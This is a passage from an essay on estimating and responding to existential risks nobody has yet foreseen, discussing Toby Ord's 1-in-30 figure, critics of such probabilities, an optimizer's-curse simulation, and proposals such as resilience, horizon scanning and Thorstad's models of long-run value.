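The risk researcher Ortwin Renn told the House of Lords that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of his scheme for classifying risks. It sorts risks by how people should manage them, taking account of how uncertain the estimates are and whether the damage would be reversible. Its "Pandora's box" class covers dangers with uncertain likelihood and impact whose damage would be lasting and widespread, so assessors do not have to place a doubtful probability on a grid. Somebody still has to name the danger first, which makes the scheme more useful for unlisted risks than for unforeseen ones.

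The US government has a separate assessment for global catastrophes, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Even perfect estimates for all six would not add up to the total risk of a global catastrophe.

Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also search for systemic risks not on this list, including threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the search gives no probability for the risks they fail to find.

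### Buying capacity without a probability

To set prices and reserves, insurers have to estimate the risk from events missing from their lists. Governments can mostly provide generators, stockpiles and trained staff without estimating how likely an unlisted disaster is, although they still have to decide how much to provide.

The insurers' formula does not work well for a table like Ord's. Much of an insurer's uplift comes from missing events being more expensive than recorded ones, but existential risk assessors usually treat all existential catastrophes as about equally bad. Their uplift would therefore depend only on the frequency of the missing events, which is the input insurers have the least evidence for and choose by judgement.

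The British scales would also obscure Ord's estimate. Spread evenly over a century, his 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers comes to about 0.17% in any five years. The register's lowest band covers everything below 0.2%, so a risk of that size would get the same score as one a thousand times smaller. The impact scale stops at 5, the score given to a national power cut, so an event that killed everyone could not score higher. A low position on such a grid is therefore no evidence that officials have considered an existential danger and found it negligible.

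The habit of preparing for effects when the causes are unknown does carry over to existential risk. Its main limitation is that insurers and governments rely on outside help. A bankrupt insurer's customers can turn to other firms, and a flooded region can call on the rest of the country. Nobody could send help after a catastrophe that affected all of humanity, so the spare capacity would have to survive the event.

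## Are these estimates arbitrary or impossible to test?

Nobody has to approve a figure like Ord's 1 in 30, whereas a British insurer has to justify its allowance for missing events to a regulator. Critics argue that figures like Ord's have no basis and that no future event could prove them wrong. Most of these critics write about AI or the far future, so not all of their objections apply to unforeseen dangers.

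### Do the numbers have any basis?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction, deduction or a record of good judgement.

Induction relies on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer chooses, but that is accurate enough. Deduction relies on a trustworthy model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has worked out what the man is looking for and where it might be. Astronomers can combine both methods for asteroids.

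Narayanan and Kapoor find neither basis for estimating AI risk. The extinction of animals and the industrial revolution provide almost no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them, and nobody has a theory that would settle it. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. After months of trying to persuade one another in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

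Past experience is in some ways a better guide to unforeseen risks than to AI risk. Lists of dangers have often proved incomplete, and reactor accidents and surprise insurance claims provide a record of what they left out. But that record covers only disasters that people survived, so it is evidence of how often lists omit something, not of whether an omission could end humanity's potential. Theory and forecasters' track records give less support to estimates of unforeseen risks than to estimates of AI risk, because a theory of unforeseen risks is hard to imagine and no forecaster has a record of predicting them.

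Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecast that allows for unknown unknowns has to be partly a guess. This is true of a single model, but the history of similar models can inform the guess. NASA's proposed margins for unknown risks, for example, come from comparing earlier rockets' calculated risks with their actual ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers to justify burdensome public policies. They accept forecasting existential risk as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain its reasons. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, since that claim needs some estimate too.

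### Can anyone forecast what nobody has discovered?

Vaden Masrani makes a broader complaint in *against longtermism* (2020), a critique of the view that effects on the far future matter most. He describes a donor choosing between malaria prevention, which would save about three lives for $10,000, and work to prevent a repressive world government, which would supposedly save 100. The malaria figure comes from careful measurement, the other from multiplying assumptions. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he argues that people can learn about the world from the probability calculus only when they have data to put into it.

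Ben Chugg makes a similar point in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. If one person believes that AI safety work will reduce existential risk by 5% and another believes the figure is 10⁻¹⁹%, he sees no way to decide between them. A commenter suggested comparing the two people's track records on other questions, but accepted that such checks become somewhat meaningless for very small probabilities, perhaps below 1 in 1,000. Chugg replied that he would rather judge the arguments directly. There are few arguments to judge about unforeseen dangers, so his method is not much more useful for them than the commenter's.

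The philosopher Karl Popper offered a reason to think that no evidence could ever help. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, also by Masrani, sets out the argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge, because people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow.
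3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Masrani adds that someone in 1200 could not have given the internet a low probability, because they could not have conceived of it. A physician who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as astupple applies the argument to the residual, saying that subtracting the probabilities of everything people have thought of from one doesn't give the probability of "something we haven't thought of". On this view, putting a number on an unknown discovery is like guessing in 1850 how likely people were to discover nuclear energy.

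Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that economic and technological development are also unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet people sensibly plan for them. He thought predictions about AI differ from climate forecasts only in degree. Masrani disagreed because climate models rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts extrapolate from trends, which do not last.

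Popper's argument is strongest against predictions of what people will discover. Estimating a residual only requires estimating how often they discover something dangerous and how bad it is likely to be. A person in 1200 who could not have imagined the internet could still have believed that later centuries would contain things nobody had imagined. But Masrani's warning about trends still applies, because the pace at which people recognise new dangers has varied a lot and no law determines how it will change.

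It is also hard to be completely agnostic about discoveries. If someone offered 100-to-1 odds on either side of whether a commercial fusion plant will be running by 2030, a person with no idea would have no reason to prefer one side, but most people would quickly choose. Sceptics answer that the choice reflects a feeling and gives no information about the missing science. In 1994 the mathematician Andrew Wiles almost gave up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the morning he saw how to complete it. That is a good reason for humility, but a single surprise can't show that estimates are worthless, because even events that a perfect forecaster gives a 1-in-10 chance happen one time in ten.

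Masrani also argues that the set of possible futures is infinite, so probabilities over it are undefined. For example, in an endless row of alternating black and white balls, half the balls seem to be black. But if you rearrange the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one, two thirds seem to be black. He accepts that probabilities work for infinite sets whose parts have a definite measure, but thinks the set of possible futures has no such measure.

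This matters less for a residual, because an assessor can divide all futures into three groups: catastrophe from a listed cause, catastrophe from any other cause, and no catastrophe. Probabilities for the three groups are mathematically sound if they add up to one, however many futures each group contains. But the assessor may still lack good reasons for the three numbers, which is the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised.

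### How precise is 1 in 30?

Ord warns that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and that they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range of about 1.1% to 10%. If his estimates for the other risks stay the same, the total risk ranges from 15.9% to 23.5%.

Aird's first reaction in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* was "Only a factor of 3?!" He suspected that even after years of research, people might reasonably remain unsure of the order of magnitude. For the larger risks, the error would have to be mostly in one direction, since a risk estimated at 10% can't be 1,000%, but it could be 0.1%.

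A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 comes from rounding, since an estimate rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. This fits Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000. It doesn't fit 1 in 30, which is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 3 in either direction takes 1 in 30 to about 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so Ord's range doesn't determine the order of magnitude.

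Elsewhere he allowed for more uncertainty. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the risk from AI at 2%, rather than his 10%, would not disagree with him much. He also described his AI estimate as the average of a broad range of values that a better-informed person might reach.

An average can be far from each of the values that went into it. For example, if an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the well-informed figure for unforeseen risk is 0.33%, and a 10% chance that it is 30%, they should report 3.3%, or about 1 in 30. They would expect to learn eventually that this was wrong by a factor of about ten, in one direction or the other. So 1 in 30 may be a reasonable summary of someone's beliefs without being close to the figure that better evidence would support, and a reader who sees only the estimate can't tell whether it is close.

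Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers are even a good way to communicate risk. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

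### Does the argument prove too much?

Ord's view that uncertainty usually counts against safety troubled his interviewers. Wiblin said that at some level it "proves too much", because it implies that everyone should work on whatever they know least about. Ord conceded that someone could make such a case and said it would be interesting to explore, but he didn't offer a rule for when ignorance should stop raising an estimate. He compared the difficulty to the unsolved question in the philosophy of science of how researchers pick a few hypotheses worth testing from an almost endless supply.

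Koehler suggested another possibility, that unforeseen dangers might be the most worrying but that nobody can do anything about them. This might be a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't make the dangers less likely.

Ord's principle is sound when a calculation puts the risk close to zero, because almost any correction would then raise the estimate. Unforeseen dangers have no such calculation, so the principle gives no reason to make their estimate high or low.

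Ord also conceded that extra scepticism can be useful when it corrects a bias or prevents false alarms. The most elaborate recent attack on existential risk estimates includes a claim to have found such a bias.

### Are the highest estimates the most mistaken?

When people make many rough estimates and pick the highest, they tend to pick one that is too high. This is called the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse at auctions. Sensible bidders offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning would be evidence that everyone else valued it less.

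A simulation published in June 2026 applies this to existential risk. It starts by giving an imaginary danger a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million, drawn from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare. With the default settings, only a tenth as many dangers exceed 1 in 100,000 as exceed 1 in a million. An imaginary researcher then estimates the danger with a random error:

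estimate = true probability × 10ᵉ

Here the researcher draws e from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% is capped at 100%. The researcher does this for 100 dangers, picks the highest estimate, and repeats the process thousands of times.

The probability of the top-ranked danger is overestimated by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, its estimated chance of destroying humanity was 6.64%, but the true chance was 0.00002%. This happens because the largest of 100 random errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or five orders of magnitude here, while the true probabilities differ from one another by much less.

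| Change to the simulation | Typical overestimate of the top danger |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 60,000 times |
| 10 dangers instead of 100 | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 dangers | 1 million times |
| Errors of one order of magnitude instead of two | Roughly 600 times |
| Errors of three orders of magnitude | Roughly 6 million times |
| Researcher underestimates every danger 1,000-fold on average | 10 times or more |

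A steeper power law changes the result little, while a flatter one reduces the curse because the worst dangers stand out more. When several settings are favourable at once, the top estimate can even be too low.

The curse also makes speculative dangers look worse relative to familiar ones. In another version, half of the dangers were familiar, with estimates that had errors of one order of magnitude, and half were speculative, with errors of two. The top speculative danger typically looked 175 times as bad as the top familiar one, although the familiar one was really four times as bad as the speculative one. For comparison, Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

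The general warning is a good one. The charity evaluator GiveWell once cut an estimate for deworming by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial, and the simulation's author found no similar correction in existential risk estimates. But the size of the overestimate in the simulation depends on assuming that the true risks are tiny. If the worst danger had a 1% chance of destroying humanity, nobody could overestimate it more than 100-fold, because no probability exceeds 100%. The most extreme settings gave a trillion-fold overestimate, which is possible only if true risks start far below 1 in 10 million. Someone who thinks AI might really carry a 10% risk doesn't accept that assumption.

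The author considers the power law the weakest part of the model, since it describes the sizes of earthquakes or terrorist attacks and may not describe differences between kinds of danger. The model also treats errors as independent. If assessors tend to be too worried or too relaxed about everything, their errors are partly correlated and the ranking becomes more reliable.

The curse does not apply directly to unforeseen risk, because nobody picked that risk from a ranking. The curse could still inflate Ord's figure for it indirectly, because he thought of unforeseen risk as a share of the total. If he overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, correcting them would reduce the total, and the same share of it would be a lower figure.

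The same errors have the opposite effect on the unlisted part of the residual. An assessor who wrongly judges a danger to be negligible will probably leave it off the list, and in the simulation, many of the truly worst dangers ended up in the bottom half of the ranking. An allowance for unlisted dangers has to cover such mistakes, though it would be tiny in the simulation because the true probabilities there are tiny.

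### Can probability cover what nobody has thought of?

Probability theory normally starts from a list of everything that might happen. An assessor who is unaware of some possibilities can complete the list with a catch-all such as "something else". The trouble comes when they try to learn from evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives:

P(something else, given the evidence) = P(the evidence, given something else) × P(something else) ÷ P(the evidence)

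Suppose a decade passes with no sign of a new danger. If such a decade is half as likely when an unforeseen catastrophe is coming as when none is, a 3.3% estimate falls to 1.7%, but if unforeseen catastrophes give no warning, the estimate hardly changes. Nobody knows which assumption is right, because "something else" is too vague for anyone to predict whether a warning would come.

Reverse Bayesianism is a proposed rule that people who become aware of a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. When biologists publicised the danger of mirror bacteria, an assessor who had put the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk from nuclear war would have kept that ratio under this rule. But the discovery might also have shown that engineered biology is more dangerous in general than the assessor had thought, which would be a good reason to change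 the ratio. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality.

Leaving the row out is still not safe, because an assessor who does so and calls the sum the total risk has given unforeseen dangers a probability of zero. Under the logarithmic score, which forecasting sites use, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 3.3% scores −3.4, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that this penalty for low forecasts also gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the upper end of their range. The penalty is therefore a good argument against forecasting zero, but not for choosing 3.3% over 0.1%. An assessor who doesn't want to imply zero or choose a number can state that the total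 excludes unforeseen dangers.

Someone who finds anything from 0.1% to 10% reasonable for unforeseen risk could instead report a range for the total, which would be 15.1% to 23.5% using Ord's other rows. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but a range is harder to act on. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of all unforeseen risk, and the same money could instead remove 0.1 percentage points of risk from pandemics. The programme is the worse choice if unforeseen risk is 0.1%, because it removes only 0.01 points, but much the better choice if unforeseen risk is 10%, because it then removes a full point.

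Averaging the ends of the range does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average is about 5%, and the geometric average is 1%. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is more fundamental, because people are unaware of so many possible consequences that their estimates should often be too imprecise to determine which action is better overall.

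### What a test could look like

An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to score the forecasts, so any test has to use other events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions can't be used to tell whether they overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about 100 million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

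These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so their luck differs. If they predict the same events, most of the luck cancels. Under the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 forecasts are then enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Such a tournament would be large but possible. It could show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether the same habit affects their forecasts of extinction.

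A more direct test would score the "other" category in forecasts of lesser disasters. Researchers could take old risk registers or insurers' lists, write down what counts as listed before looking at what happened, and find the share of later disasters that were not on them. Unforeseen risks make up 18% of Ord's total. If unlisted causes account for the same share of lesser disasters, they should account for about seven out of 40. If the true share is half, they should account for about 20. A few dozen cases could be enough to distinguish between these shares, so the share is much easier to test than the probability.

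Researchers would also need to test whether the result holds across subjects. The commenter who explained Ord's factor of 3 proposed testing forecasters on several sets of events and measuring how much their accuracy varies between sets. If people who assign too little probability to "other" when forecasting floods also do so for financial crises and epidemics, expecting the same mistake in existential risk would be more reasonable. The simulation's author suggests asking a research group to rank dangers in a field where the true probabilities are known, then measuring how much the group overestimates the danger it ranks first.

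Lesser disasters are an imperfect guide because they recur, so lists of them should be more complete than lists of things that have never happened. Scoring a list only by whether it included a disaster can also mislead. Covid-19 would count as a success for the UK's 2017 register, which listed new coronaviruses but badly underestimated them.

Forecasters could also predict how many new dangers people will recognise by 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind about AI, but warn that the answer often depends on how the question defines the event. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. A question about new dangers would have to specify, for example, whether a danger like mirror life counts from its first description in 1992 or from the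 warning in 2024.

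## What should be done differently if unforeseen risk is large?

Even a reliable estimate of unforeseen risk would not be enough to decide how much to spend on reducing it. That decision also depends on how much extra money would reduce the risk and how much others already spend on it. Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord's figures mainly concern the size of each risk, so their implications for careers and donations aren't obvious even to someone who fully accepts them.

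In *The Precipice*, Ord concedes that "we cannot directly work on" unforeseen risks, but he hopes that broader efforts to make the world take its future seriously will lower them. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord’s policy & research recommendations*, Aird counts ten of Ord's recommendations for natural risks, seven for nuclear war and eight for climate change. He finds none aimed specifically at the risks in the "other" row of Ord's risk table, which Ord rates as 200 times as dangerous as all natural risks together. Aird suspects that Ord found it less clear what anyone should do about those dangers. The only recommendation that mentions unforeseen risks is to get better at looking for them.

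The essay *What percentage of things that could kill us all are other* uses a simple game to argue for uncovering unknown categories of risk early, in case they hold most of the danger. A player faces 100 possible extinction events, sorted into categories, and one of them might strike on any turn. Removing a known category takes one turn, however many events it contains. The player must spend two turns uncovering an unknown category before removing it.

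Under the rules, uncovering and removing an unknown category takes three turns, so the player should start with the known categories unless the unknown ones are likely to be two or three times as big. With Ord's figures, AI and engineered pandemics would come first. Unforeseen risk can be a poor target even when the total is large, if it is made up of many small dangers. If Ord's 3.3% for unforeseen risks consists of ten equal dangers, uncovering and removing one of them would cut the risk by about 0.11 percentage points per turn, roughly the same as removing nuclear war.

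### What the proposals would catch

| Proposal | Dangers it could catch | Dangers it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Those already possible, or hinted at in published research | Those that depend on undiscovered science |
| Risk assessment inside research fields | Accidents and misuse that specialists could foresee | Slow harm from products that millions of people use |
| General resilience and recovery | Disasters that leave survivors | A permanent dystopia, or anything that kills everyone |
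| Better institutions | Those that give people time to respond | Those that strike suddenly |
| A fund for later dangers | Those that appear decades from now, with some warning | Those that arrive soon or without warning |

Horizon scanning is a regular, organised search for early signs of new dangers. It might have picked up the neglected 1992 warning about mirror life. In the Global Challenges Foundation report, Pamlin and Armstrong also suggest using sensors and surveillance to detect dangers early. But they warn elsewhere that mass surveillance could help a dictatorship, so the surveillance could increase the risk of a permanent dystopia.

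Some researchers think proper risk assessment in fields where unknown dangers are possible could reduce the risk considerably. But institutions may convince themselves that their own research is harmless. No immunologists attended the 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria, which suggests that assessors should include people from outside the field.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to compare such measures. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. Extinction requires all three to fail:

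chance of extinction = c × g × e

The risk of extinction is the product of c, the chance that a catastrophe happens, g, the chance that it then becomes global, and e, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves the risk, so planners should spend wherever the next halving is cheapest. With a large budget, that usually means spending on prevention, response and resilience, because each gets harder to improve as the easy measures run out. For an unforeseen danger, c is hard to reduce because nobody can design a specific safeguard, so response and resilience become relatively more attractive.

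Preparing for food shortages is a good example of resilience, since many disasters could ruin harvests. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* cites forecasts of a more than 10% chance this century for each of three disasters: a nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption that changes the climate, and a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of ocean currents. Ord recommends research on food substitutes for a severe and lasting shortage. A food source that needed little sunlight would also help if something unforeseen darkened the sky.

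Refuges could protect people from a disease that travellers carry or a temporary change in the environment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. No refuge would help much if the danger reached everywhere people could live, and a hostile AI might search for survivors.

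Pamlin and Armstrong also recommend preserving knowledge and preparing to rebuild essential infrastructure. They mention a 2013 paper that found no published research on recovery from global catastrophes. Such neglect is a better reason to fund research on a subject than the size of the risk alone, because the first researchers in a field can often make progress with little money.

Aird thinks the best responses to risks listed as "other" or unforeseen include research into which global problems matter most, building up the effective altruism movement, and improving how institutions make decisions. These could help people identify, handle or rule out many different dangers. Pamlin and Armstrong favour global coordination for similar reasons, but warn that it is as necessary for building a bad system of world governance as for building a good one.

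In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens suggests a fund that would invest its money for decades or centuries and spend it only once existential catastrophe seemed likely enough. At 3% a year above inflation, £1 million would grow to about £19 million in a century. But the fund's managers would need to recognise that the risk had risen and have enough time to buy a defence. If AI brings a century's worth of discoveries in a decade, the fund will have grown by only about a third when the resulting dangers appear.

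### Broad or targeted work?

Most of these proposals are what Beckstead calls broad interventions. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, explains that a broad intervention affects the future in many ways, while a narrow or targeted one aims at a specific effect. Broad interventions can differ in how directly they work. Promoting peace reduces risk in many ways, each through a long chain of events, while a food reserve helps in many disasters through a much shorter chain.

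Supporters of broad work appeal to history. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to use them well. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, but becoming a teacher might help. Brian Tomasik similarly argues that an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have misjudged which specific issue would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace and good institutions would be valuable.

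Ord replies that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed only since about the mid-20th century, so targeted work can achieve far more now than it could in 1800. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work.

His first point is convincing for AI and engineered pandemics, but it does not apply to dangers that nobody has described. For those, a modern planner is still in much the same position as Tomasik's altruist. His second point is a good reason not to give more money to areas like general education, which already have large budgets. It is a weaker objection to funding food substitutes or plans for rebuilding, which are broad but receive much less attention.

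Dickens says the most straightforward response to large unknown risks would be to spend relatively more on making civilisation robust and less on particular known risks. But he adds that this might not matter much, because known risks seem easier to reduce and the world already severely neglects them. For example, a programme that screens orders for synthetic DNA has a clear task. Its managers can test whether it catches dangerous orders, but there is no similar test of whether society has become robust against unknown risks.

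*Focus on Civilizational Resilience over Cause Areas* goes further than Dickens and claims that general resilience is the only effective way to deal with unknown high-impact problems. That seems too strong, because people can sometimes find an unknown danger and then prevent it. For example, once biologists recognised the danger of mirror life, funders could refuse to pay for it.

### Starting from how societies break

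A different way to plan for unnamed dangers is to study the weaknesses they might exploit. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the way the hazard and the vulnerability come into contact. An earthquake, for instance, threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions could fail in a quake of that size.

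Some vulnerabilities result from inaction, such as not building a warning system for supervolcanoes, and others from common practices, such as relying on the same few staple crops around the world. Governments also maintain some on purpose. For example, nuclear powers may keep missiles ready to launch on a warning because they believe this readiness deters an attack, even though warning systems can fail.

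Liu and colleagues argue that listing hazards draws attention to sudden, spectacular events. Past civilisations often collapsed slowly, through several interacting problems, and even a small shock could cause a weak society to collapse. People can start fixing weaknesses before they know which hazard will strike. Removing one prominent hazard may also give policymakers a false sense of security, or an excuse to avoid more difficult reforms.

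Repairing a weakness reduces the risk from every hazard that would cause harm through it, including unforeseen ones. A wider variety of crops, for example, could help against an undiscovered plant disease as well as a known one. The UK uses similar reasoning when it plans for consequences that different emergencies share, though for much smaller disasters.

But a list of vulnerabilities can be as incomplete as a list of hazards. A planner in 1930 would have had to identify the ozone layer as a weak point decades before anyone knew that CFCs could damage it. The formula is more useful as a set of questions than as a calculation, because nobody has defined units for its three terms. Liu and colleagues also accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable, would be so extreme that people could only tackle the hazard itself. They present their approach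 as an addition to work on hazards, which seems right.

### Does lasting risk make this century matter less?

The case for reducing existential risk often depends on the huge number of people who might live in later centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high risk can weaken this case. If later centuries are also dangerous, humanity will probably not have a very long future even if it survives this one.

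His simplest model assumes that every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. If humanity survives this century, its expected value from now on, including this century, is v ÷ r. An action that cuts only this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so:

value of the action = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the size of the risk cancels out. That is still extremely valuable, but Thorstad is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty.

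Unforeseen risk strengthens his argument because it may remain even if people deal with every danger they know about. Suppose people survive this century and permanently remove all the listed human-made dangers. They would still face a natural risk of 0.01% per century and perhaps some unforeseen risk.

| Unforeseen risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of removing 1 percentage point of risk now |
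|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 centuries |
| 0.1%, as in Pamlin and Armstrong | 910 | 9 centuries |
| 3.3%, as in Ord | 30 | 0.3 centuries |

If Ord's figure applies in every later century, preventing a catastrophe now is worth less than 1/300 of what it would be without unforeseen risk. High risk still reduces the value of prevention if later centuries become more valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates that if the value of a century grows steadily, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century when it is 20%.

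In the model, protection is worth more if it lasts. If the risk is 1 in 30 in every century, cutting it by a tenth for this century alone is worth 0.1 centuries, while cutting it by a tenth in all centuries is worth 3.3. Better institutions might have lasting effects, but Thorstad doubts that actions today could much alter risk in the very distant future. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that change over time and to actions whose effects last for different periods.

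Those who still expect an enormous future reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which risk will fall sharply. Thorstad agrees that this could make their argument work, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. With a 20% risk per century during that period and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only three centuries if it lasts 20.

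He doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Writers who hope that humanity will become wiser rarely explain how this would reduce the risk so much. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology could keep creating dangers. Settling other planets would help most against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of Ord's total. His doubts apply especially to unforeseen risk, because people would keep drawing inventions from Bostrom's urn after dealing with the known dangers.

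*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some dangers come from a transition and do not recur every century. Superintelligent AI, for example, might destroy humanity when it arrives, but if people survived, much of the danger might pass. A benign AI might also remove other risks, a possibility that Thorstad's 2022 paper sets aside. The essay gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

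Even a 10% chance that unforeseen risk disappears after this century makes a large difference. If the risk otherwise stays at 1 in 30 per century, the expected future is about 1,030 centuries, and removing a percentage point of risk now is worth about 10 centuries instead of 0.3.

The average size of unforeseen risk therefore matters less to this argument than the chance that later centuries will be safe. In the earlier example of an urn with a 90% chance of containing no black balls, this century's unforeseen risk is also 1 in 30, but removing a percentage point of listed risk is worth about 90 centuries.
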